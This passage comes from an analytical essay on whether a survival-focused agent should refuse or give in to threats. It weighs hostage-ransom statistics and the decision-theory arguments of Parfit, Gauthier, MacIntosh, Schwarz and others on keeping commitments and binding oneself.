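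Some of the other figures are less certain because some outcomes are unknown. New America reports that 43% of American hostages died, remained in captivity or were unaccounted for, compared with 19% of all Westerners. Without the unknown cases, the figures fall to 28% and 12%. The database also relies largely on public sources. *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, New America's announcement of the report, lists press coverage, government documents, academic studies and information from the charity Hostage US. If a family quietly pays and the hostage comes home, the case may never appear in such records, so the database could overstate how deadly kidnapping is.

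Jenkins also points out that jihadist groups were at war with the United States and wanted revenge. They might have killed many Americans even if Washington had paid. Britain's record suggests that captors' motives matter a great deal. Under the same British government policy, jihadist groups killed 32% of their British hostages, while other groups killed 6%. Some of the other groups wanted cash, which relatives or employers could provide.

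France allows a comparison within one country. New America recorded 16 deaths of French hostages, 12 of them after a failed attempt in 2010 to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau. President Sarkozy then promised fewer ransoms and more rescues. Deaths increased, but France was changing two policies at once and never stopped paying altogether. At least five of the 12 deaths, including Germaneau's, involved raids or reprisals for them. The increase is therefore as much evidence of the danger of rescue attempts as of the danger of refusing to pay.

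Rescues can also endanger hostages whose ransom has been paid. In 2014 American forces tried to free the journalist Luke Somers from al-Qaeda in Yemen. He was being held with Pierre Korkie, a South African whose captors had been paid a $200,000 ransom and had agreed to release him. Both men were killed, Korkie hours before he was due to go free. His death counts towards the concession risk, q, although neither the payment nor any treachery by his captors caused it.

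The fate of some hostages may also have depended on who was held with them. Jenkins notes that terrorists may kill an American to gain leverage over other countries whose citizens they hold. Kidnappers with many captives sometimes kill a few to make the remaining families pay quickly. These are real cases of the audience effect that Armstrong described, in which punishing one refuser makes threats against others more profitable. The Americans' death rate may therefore reflect how refusers fare when others pay. If every government had refused, killing one hostage would have brought in no ransoms for the others.

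Kidnappers may also punish people for encouraging resistance. Felix Batista, an American kidnapping consultant, disappeared in Mexico just after giving businessmen a seminar on avoiding abduction. People saw it as a warning from kidnapping gangs.

### Combining the two effects

Refusing is safer for Alice only if n_R × e is less than n_C × q. The hostage figures give rough values for each term, if American hostages stand in for refusers and most other Western hostages for conceders.

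| Hostages compared | Death rate for refusers (e) | Death rate for others (q) | Share of kidnappings that refusal must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jihadist groups, Americans and other Westerners | 47% | 12% | more than 74% |
| All groups, Americans and Westerners other than Britons | 18% | 4% | more than 77% |
| ISIS in Syria, Americans and continental Europeans | 100% (4 of 4) | at most 12.5% (2 of 16) | at least 87.5% |

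Brandt and colleagues' results imply that refusal prevents between 21% and 47% of kidnappings, which is not enough in any row to offset the higher death rate under refusal. With their estimate most favourable to refusal and the first row's death rates, refusers would suffer 100 kidnappings and 47 deaths for every 187 kidnappings and roughly 22 deaths among conceders. If New America is right that refusal has no clear effect on the number of kidnappings, the comparison is even worse for refusers.

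Hostility towards Americans could reverse this conclusion. To judge which policy is safer, an American should compare herself with an American whose government pays, not with a French hostage. If jihadists would kill 30% of such American hostages, instead of the 12% they kill among other Westerners, the 187 kidnappings under a policy of conceding would lead to about 56 deaths, and refusing would be safer. The two policies would be equally safe if jihadists killed about 25% of these hostages, assuming that conceding increases kidnappings by 87%, or about 37% if it increases them by only 26%.

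The recorded concessions suggest that something other than known policy explains much of the difference in deaths. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers won concessions for 23.8% of hostages from the ten reported payers and 10.7% of Americans, a difference of about 13 percentage points. Even if every concession saved a hostage who would otherwise have died, this could account for only about 13 of the 35 points between American and other Western death rates. The two sets of figures cover somewhat different kidnappings, but that is unlikely to explain all of the remaining 22 or so points.

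CTC's researchers think secret ransoms could plausibly explain why so many European hostages went free. Many news reports describe European payments, though governments deny them. If ransoms do explain the releases, conceding is much safer than refusing once a kidnapping has happened. But captors might have spared Europeans and killed Americans regardless of ransom. In that case, refusing adds less to an American's danger than the table suggests, and even a moderate fall in kidnappings could make refusing worthwhile. The available figures cannot show which explanation is right.

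### Why a government is not in Alice's position

A government that refuses a ransom survives even if the hostage is killed, and its reputation for refusing may protect other citizens from kidnapping for years. If Alice refuses Bob's threat and he kills her, she gets no such benefit. Governments can also weigh a hostage's life against goals that a survival-first agent would rank far below its own survival. Jenkins mentions depriving terrorists of money and keeping them from dictating policy, which could justify refusing even if it had no effect on the number of kidnappings.

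American hostages are also an imperfect guide to both n_R and e because a family, a company or a friendly government may pay when the United States refuses. Kidnappers have less reason to avoid Americans if somebody else usually pays, and some hostages who count as refusers survive because somebody did. If nobody else could pay, a refuser might face fewer threats than Americans do, but would be more likely to die from each one.

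Secret deals have much the same effect. In the 1980s, Iran was supposed to use the American arms it received to persuade its allies in Lebanon to free their hostages. Those allies released some hostages but kidnapped others, so they still had people to trade. When a Syrian branch of al-Qaeda freed the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014 after 22 months, his family and the American and Qatari governments denied that anyone had paid a ransom, but many people suspected otherwise. If kidnappers share such suspicions, a policy of refusing ransoms won't deter them, even when governments follow it.

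The private consultants who negotiate for families and companies probably have the best information about q. One firm where Jenkins worked handled a new kidnapping about every two weeks in the 1990s. Some consultancies recorded the demands, the final payments and whether the hostage came home. Jenkins recommends building a single database for kidnappings and says that most of the expertise is in private hands. Such records could show how often captors kill people after receiving a ransom, which figures by nationality cannot. They would be less useful for estimating n_R, because families who hire a negotiator have usually already decided to pay.

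## Whether to go on refusing when a fatal threat arrives

Suppose Alice has good reason to think that refusing threats will make her safer over the next 50 years. She adopts the policy and makes it known, and nobody threatens her for ten years. Then Bob starts his device and demands $1,000. She has a 1% chance of dying if she pays, and the device will kill her if she refuses. The policy has failed to deter Bob, and she has to decide whether to follow it anyway.

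### Parfit's coconut

Parfit described a case like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and returned to it in *Bombs and Coconuts* (2001). Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other intends. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats. He hopes to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode the bomb. The other becomes a threat-ignorer, which is the only way he can stay free. The bomber can now see that threats are useless, but in a momentary lapse he threatens to blow them both up unless the other gives him a coconut.

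Parfit thinks it was rational for the victim to become a threat-ignorer, because he could expect this to be best for him. But Parfit thinks it would be irrational for him to act like one now, because he knows that keeping the coconut will kill him. Parfit assumes that making an exception for threats that it would be disastrous to ignore would have protected the victim less well. That seems plausible, since the bomber could then have made threats of that kind.

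The victim in this story accepts a small risk of death to escape slavery, which a survival-first agent can't do. If Alice had a 1% chance of dying over the year by serving the bomber and a 2% chance by ignoring his threats, because of possible lapses, she would serve him.

Parfit's variant of the story fits Alice better. In it, the victim knows that he would already be dead if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because he would have obeyed a fatal order. If obeying such orders gave a slave a 10% chance of dying within the year, Alice would become a threat-ignorer purely to stay alive, and would then face the bomber's demand for the coconut.

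Parfit also imagines that a rescue party has just landed, so that the victim will soon be free if he gives way. He adds this because death might hardly be a loss to someone who would otherwise be a slave. The rescue party matters to Alice because it makes handing over the coconut safe. Without it, giving way might bring back the dangerous orders, and she would have to count them in the concession risk, q.

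### Three principles

Parfit uses the story to challenge Gauthier, who held that an act can be rational because it comes from a beneficial disposition, even if the agent expects the act itself to do harm. Parfit attributes two versions of this view to Gauthier, (A) and (B), and offers him a third, (C).

| | It is rational to act on a disposition if | Original story | Variant in which it once saved the victim's life |
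|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | the agent acquired it because he reasonably believed it would make his life go better | Keep the coconut | Keep the coconut |
| (B) | he has reason to believe that acquiring it did make his life go better | Hand it over | Keep the coconut |
| (C) | he has reason to believe that having it is making his life go better now | Hand it over | Hand it over |

Gauthier once accepted (A) and its conclusion that the victim should let the bomb go off. He then moved to (B), under which the victim may give way in the original story because the disposition has turned out badly. But in the variant, the disposition's past benefits outweigh the future harm from it, so (B) implies that he should refuse and die.

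This is an odd result for Alice if she wants to live to the end of the year. Without the disposition, a fatal order would have killed her in March. If she ignores the threat, the bomb will kill her in October. She is dead by December in both cases, so the two tie on survival, and the seven extra months of life break the tie in favour of having acquired the disposition. By (B), it is therefore rational for her to let the bomb kill her, although she could live by giving up a coconut.

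Parfit asks why anyone should die for a disposition merely because it was once useful. He adds that even Gauthier must think it rational for the victim to try to lose the disposition now. If keeping it is irrational, it is hard to see why acting on it would be rational. The victim may be unable to bring himself to hand over the coconut, which might excuse him from some criticism but wouldn't make his refusal rational.

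(C) gives the answer Parfit wants in every version. But accepting it would undermine Gauthier's aim of showing that it is rational to keep agreements. Trustworthiness helps a person while he is making an agreement, but once the other side has done its part, he may gain by secretly breaking his word, and (C) would allow him to. Similarly, Alice's disposition to refuse is useful until Bob threatens her. After that, (C) supports refusing only if the disposition is at that moment protecting her from something worse.

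### Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) sets out a more careful test. Its main example has two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. One needs help next week, and his neighbour will give it only if she believes he will help her in return. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the favour. If she can tell that he will break his word, he will harvest alone.

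Gauthier concludes that people should judge a way of deliberating by everything it makes possible, including the neighbour's help, and not only by the acts it recommends. But some commitments are foolish, such as a promise to meet a friend on a day needed to prepare for an important interview. To separate these from the rest, the agent compares two expectations when the time comes to act:

1. How well her life will go if she keeps the commitment.
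2. How well it would have gone if she had never made any commitment of that kind.

If keeping it is at least as good, she keeps it. If not, she forgets the commitment and does whatever is now best.

The farmer should return the help, because he is still better off than if he had harvested alone. A single threat normally fails this test, because someone who threatens costly retaliation and is ignored would end up worse off by retaliating than if he had never made the threat. Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that a threat worth making is worth carrying out. He abandoned this view because an agent whose threat fails learns that making it was a mistake.

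A firm with a general policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than it would be without the policy. Gauthier makes an exception for what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the threatener if they failed. The harm from carrying one out would outweigh everything the policy had gained or could be expected to gain, so a rational agent would not carry it out. Since she knows this, she cannot sincerely make the threat.

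Gauthier mentions that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to a would-be threatener, but he doesn't apply his test to such a policy. Suppose that if Alice always conceded, she would face two threats a year, each with a 1% chance of death. Her chance of living through the 50 years would be about 37%. As a refuser, she expects one threat every 25 years, typically with a 20% chance of being carried out, so her chance of survival is 67%. The table shows how the test applies to a threat that reaches her after ten years.

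| Execution risk of this threat | Chance of living through the other 40 years if she refuses | Chance for all 50 years if she had never adopted the policy | Gauthier's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 37% | Refuse |
| 49% | 37% | 37% | About equal |
| 100% | 0% | 37% | Drop the policy |

The test is more demanding than act-level reasoning. Even if Alice could pay secretly, which would give her about a 72% chance of living through the other 40 years, under the test she should still refuse a threat with a 20% execution risk. But she doesn't have to refuse when refusal means certain death, just as someone who has made an apocalyptic threat doesn't have to carry it out. A rational Alice could therefore never have sincerely adopted a policy of refusing every threat. At most, she could adopt a policy of refusing threats that are less than about 49% likely to kill her, and Bob could get around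 that by building a more reliable device.

Even this limit disappears if Alice learns that the policy saved her life in its third year. Without the policy, she would have had no chance of living through the 50 years. Refusing Bob's device also leaves her with no chance, which is no worse, so by this test she should refuse. Whether she should die then depends on whether she happens to know about an earlier escape, which has no bearing on whether she can survive now.

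Gauthier admits that no way of deliberating can look best from every point in a person's life. A sincere apocalyptic threat might save someone from a serious misfortune, but under his theory a rational person cannot make one.

### MacIntosh's criticism and his alternative

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that this sacrifice is too great. He imagines a superpower's leader who wants to minimize harm. Her enemy will probably attack unless she sincerely intends to retaliate, and he can see through a bluff. Under Gauthier's test, she cannot form this intention, since retaliating would only add to the harm. The test thus protects her from an unlikely disaster but exposes her to an almost certain one. Similarly, if Alice cannot sincerely intend to refuse deadly threats, she avoids the small danger of having to refuse one but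 may face a larger danger from the many threats that follow.

MacIntosh also objects that the theory's advice is contradictory. The leader could have herself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. According to the theory, she should do this because her life would go worse otherwise, but she also should not, because it would leave her with an irrational intention. This objection is less damaging to Parfit, who already thinks it can be rational to make oneself irrational and recommends taking a drug that does so in Schelling's Case.

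MacIntosh's third criticism applies to promises as well as threats. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer's willingness to return the favour can no longer affect what the neighbour does. If the farmer again asks which way of deliberating would be best for him, he will pick one that lets him leave for Florida. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. Similarly, once Bob's device is running, Alice's willingness to refuse can no longer affect what he does. If she then chooses her disposition afresh, she will choose to pay.

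MacIntosh's solution is for the leader to change what she wants before forming her intention. Instead of wanting to minimise all harm, she comes to want to minimise all harm except harm done in carrying out a threat that she had to make. The change is rational by her old desires because it makes an attack less likely. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating is rational by her new desires, and she has no wish to change back. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person's desires would change like this automatically, just as beliefs change in response to evidence.

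Alice could put survival first except when she is threatened by someone her refusal might have deterred. If this exception lowers her total chance of death, she has a reason to adopt it. But when the device starts, she no longer puts her survival first. MacIntosh's argument therefore gives a survival-first agent a reason to change its priorities, but doesn't show that it should refuse while it still puts survival first.

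One useful limit on his exception is that the new desire concerns only people the commitment might have influenced. If Alice discovers that Bob would have threatened her whatever her policy was, she can give in to him.

### The updateless reply and Schwarz's objection

An agent that follows updateless decision theory can go on refusing without changing its goals or comparing its life with the one it would otherwise have had. When Alice chose her policy, she took into account the danger that someone would threaten her despite it, so although the threat is bad news, she still refuses.

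Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls advice of this kind insane. He imagines someone who can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep a ruinous secret. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and the victim is certain never to be in such a situation again, so refusing would not serve as a signal. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because he probably wouldn't have been blackmailed if he were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

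Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure success. Once Bob's device is running, those who pay have a 99% chance of survival and those who refuse have none. Over a lifetime, refusers may do better because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should take this into account, but he treats how to design an agent as a separate question from what the agent should do once someone has blackmailed it.

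Parfit similarly argues that a beneficial policy needs the disposition, and that the harmful acts it produces are unwelcome side effects. One can agree that Alice should be someone who will refuse and still call her refusal irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this division between disposition and act because they think a theory of rational choice should recommend the choices that make up the best policy.

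Their dispute leaves out the possibility of a better policy than refusing everyone. In the earlier example with four groups of threateners, a refuser received 0.27 threats a year, but only 0.02 came from people who would have left her alone if they had understood her policy. When a threat arrives, she can be about 93% sure that it comes from someone whom refusing does not deter. An updateless agent already knew this when it chose its policy, so the threat's arrival alone doesn't change its mind. But it could have chosen a policy of giving in to any threatener it recognises as impossible to deter.

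If Alice conceded only to the people she couldn't deter, recognised all of them, and attracted no new threateners by making this exception, she would face about 0.0125 fatal threats a year, compared with 0.21 if she refused everyone and 0.10 if she conceded to everyone. Other threateners would try to pass as people she couldn't deter. If they all succeeded, she would in effect be conceding to everyone, and the figure would be about 0.10 again. With these numbers, the exception has a large potential benefit and little downside.

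### Keeping faith with a past self

Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to make refusal easier to accept by giving up the claim that it is rational. Everyone agrees that it would be good to bind oneself in advance against blackmail, so Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person who later refuses blackmail is being loyal to her past self. Schmied uses "commitment theory" to mean the study of how people should force their future selves to be irrational, and leaves the question of which choices are rational to decision theory. He thinks commitment theory recommends the same acts as functional decision theory, though he prefers the more ambitious view that commitment theory is meant to replace.

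Schmied tests the idea on a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box contains a glitter bomb that will take her hours to clean up. A predictor, now long dead, put a live bomb in the left-hand box if he predicted that she would see it and take the right-hand box. Otherwise he left it empty. His predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She sees a bomb on the left. Under functional decision theory, she should take the left-hand box and burn to death, since a person who would do so almost certainly finds it empty and avoids the cleaning. Schmied describes her weeping and reaching for the glitter before she stays loyal to her past self and takes the bomb.

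Alice would readily choose the glitter. Her past self would not have accepted even a one in a trillion trillion chance of death to avoid a few hours of cleaning, so being loyal to that self doesn't require her to burn. The case troubles people who would take a tiny risk of death for convenience, which a survival-first agent would not do.

This becomes a problem for her too if we change the case slightly, so that the glitter bomb has a one-in-a-million chance of killing her. Committing in advance to the left-hand box is now much safer, because that box will almost certainly be empty. But if she sees a bomb there, she must choose between certain death and a one-in-a-million risk of death. Keeping her commitment then means burning to death, even though she cared most about staying alive when she made it and still does.

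Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, doubts that it is rational to carry out an intention just because it was rational to form it. In the puzzle, a billionaire will pay a person $1 million for intending tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin causes a day of pain, and the money arrives before the time comes to drink. Gauthier holds that drinking is rational because forming the intention was. Levy replies that the reward makes only the intention rational, since drinking earns nothing and hurts.

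He also doesn't think the intention is a binding promise to oneself. Its purpose was to serve the person's overall interests, and by tomorrow she serves them better by not drinking from the glass. The same reply applies to Alice. Her past self adopted the policy to keep her alive, but once Bob's device is running, she needs to pay to stay alive. Schmied can answer that a commitment she would abandon in such cases would not have protected her earlier. Levy's point is that this is a good reason to want the commitment but not a reason to carry it out.

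### Whether the policy can hold

Bob only has to predict what Alice will do, not settle what is rational. A threat to her life gives her the strongest reason she could have to drop the policy. If he foresees that she will drop it, her announcement doesn't deter him.

Philosophers of nuclear deterrence disagree about whether a rational person could hold such an intention. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) considers people who care above all about survival, and for whom retaliating after a nuclear attack would only make survival less likely. Kavka thought that forming the intention to retaliate could be right, but that fully rational and moral people couldn't do it without first corrupting themselves in some way. Kroon argues instead that rational people can form and keep the intention while knowing that it would be irrational to act on it. He assumes that deterrence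 is stable and carries only a minimal risk of having to retaliate.

Other philosophers try to show that resolve itself can be rational. Andreou surveys their arguments in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, including some about whether it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. If Alice never reconsidered, she would refuse out of habit. But a device about to kill her is an unusually good reason to reconsider, and Bob can give her a day to think.

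Most people can strengthen a resolution by staking something on it. They can tell their friends, or deposit money that they lose if they give in. This doesn't help Alice, because she ranks everything she could stake below survival. Even if she deposits $1 million that she would lose by paying a threatener, she will pay Bob when he threatens her life, and lose the deposit too.

Alice would be safest if everyone believed she would refuse, but she gave in to anyone who threatened her anyway. If she faces one threat every 25 years and each concession carries a 1% risk of death, she has about a 98% chance of surviving threats for 50 years. Parfit likewise observes that his islanders would do best to appear to be threat-ignorers without being so. This works only if Alice is a good deceiver and nobody learns that she gives in. Otherwise she has to make herself someone who will really refuse.

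### Ways for an agent to bind itself

Gauthier illustrates one method with the toxin puzzle. A person who wants the $1 million could have someone strap him to a couch overnight, with a tube in his mouth and a timer that releases the toxin in the morning. Gauthier uses this to argue that simply deciding to drink would be less trouble. MacIntosh points out that the straps have an advantage because the person doesn't have to choose to drink in the morning. Only the earlier decision to put them on has to be rational. MacIntosh's example is an exoskeleton that the wearer cannot remove and that presses the retaliation button for him.

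Alice can use similar methods, but they may be dangerous in themselves. If m is the number of deaths a year that she should expect from the method alone, then binding herself is safer than conceding only if

n_R × e + m < n_C × q.

With the figures from Gauthier's test, refusing leads to 0.008 fatal threats a year and conceding to 0.02, so m must be below 0.012.

Alice could make herself unable to pay by putting her money in a trust that nobody can open for 50 years. If Bob knows about the trust, he has no reason to threaten her for money. But she also can't pay a threatener who hasn't heard of it, and she can't use the money for an operation. Nor does the trust deter people from demanding that she run dangerous errands, since she can still run them.

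She could delegate control of her money to a lawyer who doesn't share her fear of her death. Unlike a lock, a lawyer can make an exception and pay a threatener who clearly could not have been deterred. But he may mistake an ordinary extortionist for one of these, give in when someone threatens him, or have something to gain from her death.

**Changing goals.** Schwarz suggests that a strong sense of pride could make someone refuse blackmail without any new decision theory. Alice would have to value pride above survival, or she would give in as soon as Bob threatened her life. Valuing pride that highly might lead her to risk death over insults as well as threats. MacIntosh's narrower exception avoids most of this danger, though Alice might still mistake an honest offer to sell her medicine for a threat and refuse to buy it.

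The next table gives each method an invented level of danger. It assumes that Bob and everyone like him can see that she has bound herself. It also assumes that the lawyer recognises half of the threateners who cannot be deterred, and that one extortionist every two years fools him.

| Method | Fatal threats a year | Deaths a year from the method itself | Chance of living through 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
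| Only announcing the policy, which nobody believes | 0.020 | 0 | 37% |
| Locking up the money | 0.008 | 0.003 | 58% |
| Delegating to a lawyer | 0.009 | 0.001 | 61% |
| Ranking pride above survival | 0.008 | 0.015 | 32% |
| Refusing only threats that might have been deterred | 0.008 | 0.002 | 61% |

The methods also differ in how well they withstand Alice's efforts to undo them. Once Bob's device is running, she will give everything she owns to anyone who can open the trust, and she will beg the lawyer to pay. Bob knows this, so the trust or the lawyer must resist a desperate person with plenty of money. If she has changed her goals instead, she won't try to change them back, since she now wants to refuse.

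However, a change of goals is much harder for others to see. Parfit's islanders can read each other's intentions, and MacIntosh's enemy can see the leader's character, but Bob may have only Alice's word that her goals have changed. Suppose a tenth of those who would threaten a conceder don't believe she has changed. Together they make 0.2 threats a year, and she now refuses them all. If each threat has a 20% chance of being carried out, that adds 0.04 fatal threats a year, twice the total she would have faced by conceding to everyone.
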